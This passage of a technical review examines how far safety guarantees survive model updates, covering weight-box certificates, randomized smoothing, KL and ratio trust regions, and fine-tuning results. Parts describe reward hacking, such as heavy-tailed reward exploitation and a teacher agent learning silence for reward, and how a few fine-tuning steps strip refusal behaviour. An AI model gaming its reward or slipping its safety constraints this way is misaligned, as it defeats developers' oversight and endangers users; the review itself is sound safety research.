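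A linear layer is also the easiest case for interval bounds. Its inputs are fixed and each class has its own weights, so no uncertain value affects two scores, and the error in the h example cannot occur. The bound on the worst-case gap between the scores is therefore exact for each text. The non-trivial guarantees that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues obtained are useful to anyone who maintains such a classifier, but they are not evidence that the method would work on the layers before it.

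### Which data support the certificate

A certificate computed on examples covers new inputs only if the examples are a fair sample and were not used to produce the model or the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say that the developer should hold the evaluation data out of training, and they add a margin for sampling error. But their printed algorithm trains the network on the first task's dataset and then uses the same dataset to search for the box. Models usually perform better on their training examples than on new ones, so the sampling margin is not valid for this reused data.

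A sound procedure needs three separate sets of examples: one to train the model, one to shape the box, and one to certify it. The examples used to shape the box aren't a neutral test of it, even if they were held out of training, because the search adjusts two limits for every weight until the box only just passes on them. Certifying the box takes little computation, just a single interval calculation over fresh examples. If the developer saves several boxes and chooses among them later, the margin has to cover them all. The settings for the language-model tests, 700 steps with a box saved every 20, would produce 35 boxes.

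Small samples are also a problem. When the algorithm uses stored data to compute a new box, it draws 200 examples from each old task. Even if these examples were fresh, the margin of error at 99 percent confidence would be almost 11 percentage points.

Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness, listing among their limitations that they compute the guarantees on the training set. InterContiNet also uses a running average over the last few batches of data to determine when to stop shrinking the box, which is an estimate and not a complete check. A developer who runs the interval calculation over the whole dataset can still prove that every model in the box gets at least a certain number of those examples right, but extending that guarantee to future inputs lacks support.

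### SafeAdapt

Anisimov and colleagues avoid the sampling problem by certifying a complete list of cases. Their method, SafeAdapt, applies the region search to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions.

The developer first supplies a rule that labels an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. On a frozen lake, the rule might label moving toward an adjacent hole as unsafe. A program applies the rule to every state and lists the dangerous states, with the safe actions in each. The developer does not need a full model of how the environment behaves. But the labels account for only the next step, and the method assumes that every listed state has a safe action, so it does not handle states in which an accident is already unavoidable.

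The search then needs a smooth measure of safety. SafeAdapt uses the total probability that the policy gives to the safe actions in a state. If M actions are safe, the policy's top choice is certain to be safe when

total probability of the safe actions > M / (1 + M).

If the M safe actions have a total probability above M / (1 + M), their average probability is above 1 / (1 + M), so the most likely safe action is also above 1 / (1 + M). The unsafe actions together have less than 1 / (1 + M), so none of them can be the top choice. With four moves, three of them safe, the threshold is 0.75. If the safe moves total 0.76, at least one has a probability above 0.25, while the unsafe move has only 0.24. No lower threshold would work in general, because when all four moves are equally likely, the safe moves total exactly 0.75 and the unsafe move ties for first place.

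A policy can fail this test and still be safe. If the only safe action has a probability of 0.25 and four unsafe actions have 0.1875 each, the top choice is safe even though 0.25 is below the threshold of 0.5. Below the threshold, raising the total probability of the safe actions can also make the top choice unsafe. Suppose two safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and the unsafe one has 0.40. If the safe probabilities change to 0.38 and 0.23 and the unsafe one to 0.39, the safe total rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the unsafe action becomes the top choice. SafeAdapt therefore has to enforce the threshold rather than just raise the total. When states differ in their number of safe actions, it applies the largest M to every state, which is stricter than necessary in some of them.

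The remaining steps follow the earlier method. SafeAdapt gives each weight its own permitted distance αᵢ from its starting value and searches for the box with the largest volume by maximizing the sum of ln αᵢ. Interval bounds must show that the safe total stays above the threshold in every listed state. The agent then learns the new task with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and SafeAdapt clips the weights to the box after each step.

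The frozen-lake test also included agents trained without any constraint. The table shows averages over ten random seeds. The soft penalty is elastic weight consolidation.

| | No constraint | Soft penalty | SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lake: safe choice in listed states | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| First lake: crossings without an unsafe move | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| First lake: reward | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
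| Second lake: reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The unconstrained agents chose safely in 88 percent of the dangerous positions, but only one crossing in ten was safe, because a single wrong choice makes the whole crossing unsafe. The average is therefore a poor guide to the risk. SafeAdapt's reward of 0.90 on the first lake also shows that the certificate covers only safety, since an agent that avoids every hole may no longer reach the goal.

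The certificate covers only the old task, and only if the agent always takes its top-scoring action. The agent's input includes a marker for the lake it is on, and the listed states all carry the first lake's marker. A policy inside the box could therefore walk into a hole on the second lake without violating anything that Anisimov and colleagues proved. The perfect reward there shows that the adapted agents avoided the holes when tested, but it doesn't guarantee that they always will. The certificate also doesn't protect the agent while it is learning, because PPO tries out actions at random. To cover the second lake, a developer would have to label its unsafe moves, verify the trained policy on them, and intersect the resulting box with the old one.

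The advantage was smaller in a second environment, where an agent collects apples and must avoid poisoned ones. Agents chose safely in 100 percent of the old task's listed states with SafeAdapt and 93 percent without it. But under every method, agents avoided poisoned apples in all measured runs of the old task, so the unsafe choices were in states they did not visit. The certificate would matter here if an agent later reached one of those states.

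The constraint hurt performance more on larger lakes. On an eight-by-eight grid, SafeAdapt kept every crossing of the first lake safe, compared with 12 percent under the soft penalty and none without a constraint. But its success rate on the second lake fell to 88 percent, while the other methods still succeeded every time. These problems are tiny by current standards. The Frozen Lake policy has two hidden layers of 64 units, and Anisimov and colleagues leave continuous states and longer sequences of tasks to future work.

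### Why the bounds loosen with depth

The error in the h example grows with every layer. Suppose h comes from a chain of earlier layers, each with a single weight of 1 that may also move by up to a. After k layers, h lies between (1 − a)ᵏ and (1 + a)ᵏ. The safe action still wins for every a below 0.25, because h stays positive and both scores share it. But interval bounds certify a only up to 0.143 with one earlier layer, about 0.054 with five and about 0.016 with twenty.

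Wide layers make this much worse. Suppose each unit takes 400 inputs with weights of 0.05 or −0.05, and each input is uncertain by r. The unit's output is then uncertain by 400 × 0.05 × r = 20r. After a second layer of the same kind, interval arithmetic gives 400r. If the signs are random and there is no activation function between the layers, the true figure is only about 16r, because most of the effects of each original input cancel in the second layer. Interval arithmetic doesn't track which effects come from the same input, so it adds them all up as if none cancelled.

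This also explains why early layers tend to freeze. In the example, uncertainty that enters before the two wide layers grows 400-fold in the computed bound, while uncertainty in the last layer's weights goes directly into the scores. A search for a large box under a fixed limit will therefore give late layers most of the freedom to change and early layers almost none. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect this in sufficiently deep networks and say that useful guarantees for large models will require careful design. They also attribute the numerical trouble in InterContiNet, whose learning rates for the box ranged from about 10³ to 10⁻²⁰, to loose bounds. In their tests on photographs, they retrained only the classifier on top of an 18-layer network.

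Freezing the early layers is acceptable if the new task, such as sorting familiar kinds of text into new categories, can use features the network already computes. If the update needs new features, the certificate would still be valid, but the model could not learn what the update was meant to teach it.

Some methods give tighter bounds than plain intervals. Anisimov and colleagues mention CROWN, which bounds a network's outputs with linear functions, and note that it takes more computation. The formulation of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also allows zonotopes, shapes that can represent how several quantities vary together. Either might recover some of the lost room, but neither paper tests them on regions of weights.

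Language models are far larger than the networks tested so far. With 4,096 inputs per unit and weights on the same relative scale, each layer would multiply the computed uncertainty by 64, and ten layers would multiply it by about 10¹⁸. Real language models contain components that change these figures, and some of these add difficulties. Attention, for example, multiplies quantities that depend on the same earlier values, which is where interval arithmetic loses the most precision.

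### Smoothing the weights of a language model

A certificate based on random noise avoids the problem of depth because it doesn't use the network's internal structure. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adapts randomized smoothing, a method originally used to protect image classifiers against altered inputs. Before running the model, the operator adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each weight. The certificate applies to the average score of these noisy models.

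Let p be the average score, from 0 to 1, of noisy versions of the base model. After an update of length d, the average score of noisy versions of the updated model is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula describes the worst arrangement of good and bad weights that is consistent with p. In that arrangement, a flat boundary separates them and the update heads straight for it. Moving a distance d brings the center of the noise d/σ standard deviations closer to the boundary or past it. The result holds for a network of any size or design, and for any fine-tuning data, including data chosen by an attacker.

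Chen and colleagues apply this to Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model with about 7 billion weights. With σ = 0.003, they show statistically that noisy versions score at least 0.9 for safety on AdvBench. The formula then guarantees an average of 0.83 after an update of length 0.001, but only 0.50 at length 0.0038 and 0.02 at length 0.01.

Measured updates are thousands of times longer:

| Change to the model | Length |
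|---|---|
| From the base version to the chat version | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful AdvBench examples | 26.9 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, lower learning rate | 37.9 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 100.9 |
| From the chat version to the official long-context version | 152.1 |

The shortest of these is about 6,800 times the length at which the guarantee falls to 0.50. Chen and colleagues list a "guaranteed region" of 0.1 for this model, but their own formula does not support that figure for σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, because it gives a guaranteed score indistinguishable from zero at that distance. Their conclusion that ordinary fine-tuning lies outside the guaranteed region is correct either way, and the gap is larger than their table suggests.

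The guarantee covers such a short distance because noise in 7 billion dimensions is long overall but short in any one direction. With σ = 0.003, a typical noise vector has a length of 0.003 × √(7 billion), or about 251, yet it moves the model only about 0.003 along any direction chosen in advance. A model can therefore tolerate random changes of length 251 and still fail after a tiny change in the wrong direction. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction, the models they examined lost all the measured abilities at the smallest step they plotted, so the short distance is not just an artifact of the proof.

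The score p is an average over the noise and the benchmark's prompts, so 0.9 could mean that every prompt gets a safe reply nine times in ten, or that one prompt in ten always gets a harmful reply. The bound applies to the noisy models, not to the updated model without noise. An operator who draws the noise once and keeps that version also loses the guarantee, since one draw may be worse than the average. Chen and colleagues give a limit on that difference, but it requires knowing how fast the score can change with the weights, and nobody has a useful value for that rate in a large network.

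They argue that harmless fine-tuning should do less damage than random noise of the same length, because its purpose is to improve the model. If so, the 251 figure would be the relevant limit, and all five updates in the table would be within it. The evidence for this is mixed. In one test, the path from the chat version to the long-context version preserved safety about as well as random directions did, but the path toward a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a harmless dataset, lost safety sooner. The table also shows that fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the model less than fine-tuning on Alpaca did, so no limit on length alone could allow the Alpaca updates and exclude the harmful one.

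Developers may be able to make models more tolerant of noise. Chen and colleagues trained a small language model with noise added to its weights throughout training, and it forgot less in later fine-tuning than models trained in other ways. They also found that the region of tolerance was nearly twice as large in a model with 32 billion weights as in the 7-billion version. But the certified distance grows only in proportion to σ, the strength of the noise. The 7-billion model would have to keep its score of 0.9 under noise about 10,000 times stronger than the 0.003 used in the certificate for the certificate to guarantee even an average score of 0.50 after the shorter Alpaca update.

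## Limiting how far behaviour may move

Trust regions limit how far training can change a policy's output probabilities, rather than its weights. Researchers in reinforcement learning devised them to stop training from making the policy worse, so most of their guarantees concern reward. Whether a trust region can also preserve a safety guarantee depends largely on how it treats actions that the base model hardly ever takes.

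### Small steps with guaranteed improvement

In reinforcement learning, a policy's choices affect which situations it meets next. A developer who estimates the benefit of an update from the old policy's experience can therefore be badly wrong, because the new policy may reach states that the old one rarely visited. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by changing the policy only slightly. Their method, conservative policy iteration, takes a candidate policy π′ that looks better and follows it for a share m of choices:

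π_new = (1 − m) π_old + m π′.

Let A be the candidate's average advantage, meaning how much better its choices are than the old policy's in the states that the old policy visits. The gain in reward is then at least

m / (1 − γ) × (A − 2mγε / (1 − γ(1 − m))).

Here ε is the size of the candidate's largest expected advantage or disadvantage in any state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and a value of 0.99 means looking about 100 steps ahead. The term with A is the gain estimated from the old data, and the subtracted term allows for unfamiliar states. With rewards between 0 and 1, an average advantage of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, Kakade and Langford recommend a share of 0.00025, so the new policy follows the candidate in one choice out of 4,000. The guaranteed gain is then 0.00125.

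Mixtures of policies are awkward to use with neural networks. *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, by Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), extended the guarantee to any policy that chooses its actions at random, by replacing the share m with a measure of distance:

true reward ≥ estimated reward − C × (largest KL(old‖new) in any state), with C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)².

In this version, ε is the largest advantage or disadvantage of any single action. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600, so a divergence of only 0.01 nats takes 396 off the estimate, even though the discounted total cannot exceed 100 if the reward is at most 1 per step. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm instead uses a fixed KL limit, which it applies to the average over visited states because checking every state is impractical. The algorithm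 usually improved the policy at each step in their tests, but the proof does not cover it. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that conservative policy iteration also still has no version for approximate methods, such as neural networks, that keeps the guarantee at every step.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, brought this reasoning closer to safety. The developer assigns costs to unsafe events and sets a limit d on the expected total. Each update may move the policy by at most δ, now measured as the average KL(new‖old) over the states that the old policy visits. They prove that after an update

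expected total cost ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the permitted excess is 0.141 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, even a policy that does the worst possible thing at every step has a total cost of only 100. The bound therefore guarantees nothing at these settings. Bringing the excess down to 1 would take a KL limit of about five billionths of a nat.

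The excess is so large because (1 − γ) appears squared. The policy has about 100 steps to act differently, and each difference can affect about 100 later steps. Achiam and colleagues did enforce cost limits while training neural networks to control simulated robots. That is useful evidence about their algorithm on those robots, but it comes from measurement, not from the bound.

### Capping the ratio of probabilities

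A different kind of limit bounds the probability of a violation directly. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, require that in every state the updated policy gives no action more than α times the probability that the base policy gives it. The probability of any particular run is the product of the probabilities of the policy's actions and of the environment's responses. The update does not alter the environment, so no run of T steps can become more than αᵀ times as likely. Adding up all the runs that violate the specification gives

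new violation probability ≤ base violation probability × αᵀ.

With α = 1.01 and 1,000 steps, the factor is about 21,000, and a risk of one in a million becomes about 2 percent. After 1,389 steps the bound reaches 100 percent. A developer can also start from an acceptable risk and solve for α. To keep the increase to a factor of ten over 1,000 steps, α can be at most 1.0023.

The bound describes the worst case, in which every action leading to a failure has become more likely by the full permitted amount. Unlike the cost bound, it starts from the base policy's risk, so a violation that was impossible before the update stays impossible.

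Nobody can check every state in advance, so SPoRt enforces the cap at each step. It computes the action probabilities of both policies and replaces the new policy's with the nearest ones that respect the cap. This takes milliseconds on a desktop computer and works in untested states. However, the operator has to keep running the base policy alongside the new one. The base policy also has to be fairly random, because if it always takes the same action, the cap leaves no room for any other.

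Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard. To keep T small, they made the robot choose actions a tenth as often as usual and limited each run to 21 steps. About 10,000 runs of the base policy gave an upper limit of 0.009 on its violation probability, with very high confidence. At α = 1.12, the bound for the new policy was about 0.1, and the average successful run shortened by 2.1 percent, from 14.0 to 13.7 steps. At about α = 1.25, the bound reached 1 and stopped being useful.

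The robot was much safer than the bound required. Over the same range of α, upper limits calculated from 1,000 test runs stayed near 0.025, and some of that figure reflects the smaller number of runs. A policy trained under the cap still had an upper limit of about 0.025 at α = 100, and its runs were 14.3 percent shorter than the base policy's. The researchers also applied the cap to a policy that had already been trained to drive straight at the goal, and at α = 100 its average path crossed the hazard. Both policies had the same cap, so the difference in safety came from their training.

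The theorem also covers changes in the environment. If a state transition becomes at most 5 percent more likely and an action at most 1 percent more likely, the factor for that step is 1.05 × 1.01. A developer could then relax premise 4, that conditions of use stay the same, but only if there is a known limit on how much they can change.

### Long responses from language models

For a language model, each token, or text fragment, counts as a step, so T can be in the thousands. Over 4,096 tokens, a cap of 1.01 on the ratio at each token would permit an overall factor of about 5 × 10¹⁷. Most recent theoretical work on language models has instead focused on improving guarantees about reward.

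Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the classical error grows with the square of the length. They use total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and equals the largest difference in the probability of any event. Suppose the total variation between the old and new policies is at most e at each token. By token t, the text so far may have drifted by up to (t − 1)e, and the choice of the next token may differ by another e. The error at that token is at most 4(t − 1)e², and adding up all T tokens gives

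error ≤ 2T(T − 1)e².

The error here is the difference between the actual change in reward and the change the developer estimates from the old policy's responses. For 4,096 tokens and a KL limit of 0.0001 nats per token, the classical bound on this error is 1,677, although the reward ranges only from 0 to 1.

The new bounds measure the drift in the text more carefully. KL divergence adds up from token to token, but total variation grows at most with the square root of that sum. A developer can also measure the divergence of the whole response, which may be far below the worst token's divergence multiplied by the length. Li and colleagues give these figures for a response of 4,096 tokens:

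| Measure of drift | Growth with length T | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case at every token | T² | 1,677 |
| Square root of accumulated KL | T^1.5 | 35.0 |
| KL of the whole response, 0.01 nats | T | 8.2 |
| Total variation of the whole response, 0.05 | T | 4.1 |

The guarantee of improvement applies only if the estimated gain exceeds the error bound. In this example, the estimate would have to be more than four times the largest possible gain, so their description of the result as non-vacuous is too generous. If the bound uses accumulated KL alone, it falls below 1 only with a limit of about three millionths of a nat per token.

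The figures in the last row support the simpler and more useful claim that if the total variation of the whole response is at most 0.05 for every prompt, no category of response, harmful or not, can become more than 5 percentage points more likely. This follows from the definition of total variation and needs no estimate of reward. But the limit would still allow something that used to happen once in a million responses to happen in about 5% of them.

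Trust Region Masking, the training method in the same paper, discards any sampled response in which the divergence at some token exceeds the limit. The remaining responses satisfy the limit, but the policy may still violate it in other contexts. Li and colleagues' guarantee requires the limit to hold in every context the model can reach, in which case masking discards nothing. A high discard rate proves that this condition fails, but a low rate is only evidence that it may hold. A context that arises once in a million responses can have a divergence of 1 nat and add only a millionth of a nat to the average.

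In experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics, masking kept training stable with a limit of either 0.05 nats on the worst token or 0.001 nats on the average. When the limits were doubled, neither was enough on its own, but applying both kept training stable. The 0.05 limit is 500 times the limit in the worked example, so the stability does not come from the theorem.

In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive a bound that uses the average divergence at each token instead of the maximum. The error is at most four times the largest reward times the sum of these averages. With an average total variation of 0.005 over 4,096 tokens and a largest reward of 1, the bound is about 82, compared with 839 for their version of the classical bound.

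Qi and colleagues' main practical change is to PPO, the standard algorithm for this kind of training. PPO stops encouraging a change once the probability of a sampled token has risen or fallen by more than a set ratio, often 20 percent. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO blocks further increases. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 is within the limit, although it moves far more probability. Their method replaces the ratio with an estimate of total variation or KL divergence. A total variation limit of 0.15, for example, would block further falls in the common token's probability but allow the rare token's probability to keep rising.

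This made learning faster and more stable. On 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model was known to be able to solve, methods without a trust region eventually collapsed, while the new method reached almost perfect scores. In one unstable method, at most 0.5 percent of updates caused the instability. These updates sharply reduced the probability of a likely token after a poor result.

The change makes the limit less useful for safety, because a rare token that may start a harmful reply can now become a hundred times more likely. PPO's clipping made such an increase harder but did not rule it out, since it acts only on sampled tokens and only removes the incentive to move further. The comparison shows that a limit designed for stable learning can be loosest on rare tokens, where a safety guarantee needs it to be strict.

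The bounds for language models limit errors in predicted reward, not harm. If the reward model gives a high score to a dangerous answer, a policy's reward can rise exactly as predicted while the policy becomes more dangerous. A developer could replace the reward with a measure of harm, as Achiam and colleagues do with costs, but a bound that allows an error of 4.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 would be no more useful for harm than for reward.

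### What a small KL budget permits

The effect of a KL limit on a rare output can be calculated exactly. Let q be the output's probability before the update and p its probability afterwards. The cheapest way to raise one output's probability is to lower all the others in proportion, which costs

KL(new‖old) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For the opposite order, p and q change places. The table shows the highest probability that a budget of 0.02 nats allows. The last column gives the result of a ratio cap of 1.02, which also keeps KL(new‖old) below 0.02.

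| Probability before the update | Limit on KL(new‖old) | Limit on KL(old‖new) | Ratio cap of 1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 1.02 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.02 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 2.0% | 1.02 in a trillion |
| Zero | Zero | 2.0% | Zero |

An output with a probability of one in a million can thus become almost 3,000 times more likely under KL(new‖old) and 20,000 times more likely under KL(old‖new). Making the output a million times rarer in the old policy reduces its permitted probability under KL(new‖old) only from 0.3 to 0.1 percent, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of the original probability. Under KL(old‖new), the original probability hardly matters, because almost all of the divergence comes from making the other outputs slightly less likely. That limit therefore permits even an output that the old policy never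 produced.

These are the largest increases the budget permits. An ordinary update may use the budget on something harmless, such as a change in tone, but a safety guarantee has to allow for the worst case.

The budget must also apply to the whole response, because a per-token limit that looks strict can allow almost any change over a long answer. Raising an output's probability from q to 1 uses ln(1/q) nats of the budget, or 13.8 nats if q is one in a million. A limit of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 1,000 tokens, which is more than enough to turn a one-in-a-million response into the model's only response.

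### Anchored and moving limits

An anchored limit restricts how far every version of the policy may move from the same base model, while a moving limit restricts how far each version may move from the one just before it. The methods of Schulman, Achiam, Li, Qi and their colleagues all use moving limits, which suit them because the data for each update come from the latest policy. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still states the theoretical guarantee in this form, relative to the policy that generated the data.

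A moving limit, which is measured from the previous version, can let the policy drift far from the base model. For example, if an output starts with a probability of one in a million and each update is limited to 0.02 nats of KL(new‖old), the first update can raise the probability to 0.3 percent, the second to 1.9 percent and the third to 5.2 percent. After nine updates it can exceed 50 percent. An anchored limit of 0.02 nats, measured from the base model, would cap it at 0.3 percent however many updates there were. Even an anchored limit of 0.18 nats, the sum of the nine updates' limits, would allow only 2 percent. An organisation that approves each release by comparing it with the last one is using a moving limit.

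In practice, the usual anchor for a language model has been a soft penalty. Training maximises the reward minus β times KL(new‖base), where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum of this objective:

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β).

Suppose a harmful reply has a base probability of one in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1 point above every other reply. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reply's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises its probability to 2.2 percent. Halving β to 0.05 raises the probability to 99.8 percent. Like a soft penalty on weight changes, the KL penalty sets no fixed limit. Any KL figure also depends on which prompts the developer uses to measure it.

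Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, reported that all the leading language models of the time were trained with such a penalty for moving away from a base model. Training for reasoning does not always include one. Qi and colleagues' objective and Li and colleagues' update rule limit only the distance from the policy that generated the latest responses, not the distance from the base model. These are research methods, and the leading developers may train their released models differently. But a method described as "trust region" or "PPO" does not necessarily keep a model close to its base model, so a developer has to check the objective itself.

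It can even be unclear which policy counts as the "old" one. Developers often use one program to generate responses and another to train on them, and rounding differences give the two slightly different probabilities for the same weights. In models that send each token to a few of many specialised components, a tiny difference can change which components are used. Li and colleagues describe a token whose probability is 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other. Qi and colleagues found that training stayed stable when they measured the limit from the probabilities used to generate the text, and collapsed when they used probabilities recomputed by the training program. A limit that holds in the training program may likewise fail in the program that serves users.

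### Rewards with extreme errors

An anchored KL limit is meant to keep a policy where the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the limit can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential function. A policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

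The policy can raise its average reward while staying close to the base model by very occasionally producing extremely overrated responses. Suppose the base model's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. To add at least 10 to the average reward, the policy can exceed 1,000 in 1 percent of its responses, which gives a KL divergence from the base model of about 0.15 nats. It can also exceed 100,000 in one response out of 10,000, which reduces the divergence to about 0.0024 nats. If the base model's chance fell exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, the divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases.

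If true usefulness has no heavy tail, the resulting policy is about as useful on average as the base model, however high its measured reward, so the problem is mainly a lack of improvement. The consequences are worse if harm itself has a heavy tail. By the same theorem, a policy very close to the base model can then have much higher expected harm because of rare but extreme events.

Kwa and colleagues also give reasons why current reward models may avoid the problem. A reward with an upper limit, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, cannot produce unlimited gains. They tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion weights and one with 7 billion, and found mostly light tails. The result was ambiguous only for the larger model on random text. They also searched for text with an unusually high reward. A policy that gave the best example in 1 percent of its responses would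 diverge by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

These tests suggest that the extreme failure is less likely for similar reward models, but they do not show that a KL limit is sufficient. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text. The theorem that guarantees good results for light-tailed errors also assumes that the errors are independent of true usefulness, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. They cite earlier experiments in which usefulness fell under heavy optimisation. Capping the reward can also introduce a new error. For example, a trading system with capped rewards may receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

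### A base model that imitates someone trustworthy

Cohen and colleagues raise a different objection, to the anchor itself. A base language model learns to predict what people write. Even if developers trust those people, keeping a policy close to the base model in KL divergence does not guarantee that it will behave as they would. Suppose the people never take some action, but the model gives it a probability of 0.001 because the training data cannot rule it out. The model is still an excellent imitation, with a KL(people‖model) of only 0.001 nats. A policy identical to the model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because the policy sometimes does what they never do.

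Their main theorem shows how an agent could exploit this uncertainty. The theorem assumes an ideal imitator that weighs every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that describes the people's behaviour, there is another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then maximises reward. Past data can't distinguish the two programs because the event has never happened. If the second program is 20 bits longer, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the first one's weight. An agent that adopts the second program's behaviour moves only about 14 nats from the imitator in total, however long it continues.

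More data would help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this process is extraordinarily slow. They conclude that a limit which looks adequate in familiar situations may provide little protection in new ones.

The researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. One copy played a student, and the agent played a teacher who was rewarded more when the student's replies sounded more positive. The researchers first tried an ordinary KL penalty. A weaker penalty became too small to matter once the agent found a rewarding strategy, while a stronger one prevented the agent from learning at all. They then built into the policy a hard KL limit of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

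With a total divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which the base model also assigned high probability to further silence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. Another language model preferred the base model's conversations to the 10-nat agent's in 85 percent of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent. The effect was no weaker in longer conversations, even though the same total budget allowed less divergence per token.

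The result supports the claim that an agent can redirect an imitative model into simple, unhelpful behaviour with little measured change from the original model, but it does not confirm the whole theory. The failure observed was silence, which was harmless and was simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. The theorem also concerns an ideal imitator that nobody can build. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge these limits, but expect the problem to matter more as models reason more carefully about what they do not know.

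Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would not help. Under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are provably those that maximise the reward, even when the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted people. One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any explanation of the trusted people's behaviour that remains plausible. When these probabilities add up to less than 1, the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the trusted people. However, nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator for a large model, and the system may have to stop and ask for help at inconvenient times.

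The objection is weaker when the developer has verified the base model itself, because the anchor is then the policy that the evidence covers, whether or not it resembles any person. The developer still needs that evidence to hold in unprecedented situations, and a KL limit still lets the base model's rare failures become common.

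## What small updates do to aligned language models

Premise 2 is that every policy in the envelope meets the specification. For language models, most of the evidence on this premise comes from experiments, because smoothing certificates cover only changes thousands of times smaller than a normal update. Researchers take an aligned model, meaning one trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tune it a little, and count the harmful requests it then answers. These tests cannot prove the premise, but finding one unsafe model inside a proposed envelope disproves it.

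### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues found that as few as ten training examples could undo a model's safety training. Ordinary instruction data with no harmful content could also weaken it.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning on harmless data in newer models. They trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about 25 gradient steps on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. The share of unsafe answers on a benchmark of harmful prompts rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 7.3 to 63.6 percent.

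Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent this. One version of the Llama model, trained on 256 additional safety examples, went from 0 to 85.7 percent, and another, trained on about 10,000, went from 0 to 59.6 percent. A developer who tested both versions before the update would have seen the same perfect score.

The Llama update used little data, but it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0 percent, so the damage extended well beyond refusals. Qwen lost less than 5 points on the same test and still became unsafe, which is better evidence that a model can become unsafe while keeping most of its other abilities.

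LoRA did much less damage with the same 100 examples. At rank 32, the Llama model answered only 2.4 percent of the harmful requests. With 5,000 examples it answered 44.8 percent, although its MMLU score was still 65.3. The Qwen model reached only 9.1 percent under the same conditions. A rule that permits any LoRA update of a given rank would therefore have allowed both a safe Llama model and an unsafe one.

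Removing suspicious training examples helped only partly. Guo and colleagues ranked the Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful data. After training on the 100 least similar examples, the Llama model answered 52.7 percent of harmful requests, compared with 76.2 percent after training on 100 random examples.

The damage was easy to repair. Ten safety examples brought the unsafe answers back to zero after the 100-example update, and 50 did so after the 5,000-example update. When Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's internal state from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, they restored 96.9 percent of the lost preference for words that refuse over words that comply. They conclude that fine-tuning leaves the model's internal signs of a harmful request mostly intact but disrupts the last step in turning those signs into a refusal. The repair is also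 an update, so the repaired model needs its own safety evidence.

### Random changes and trained changes

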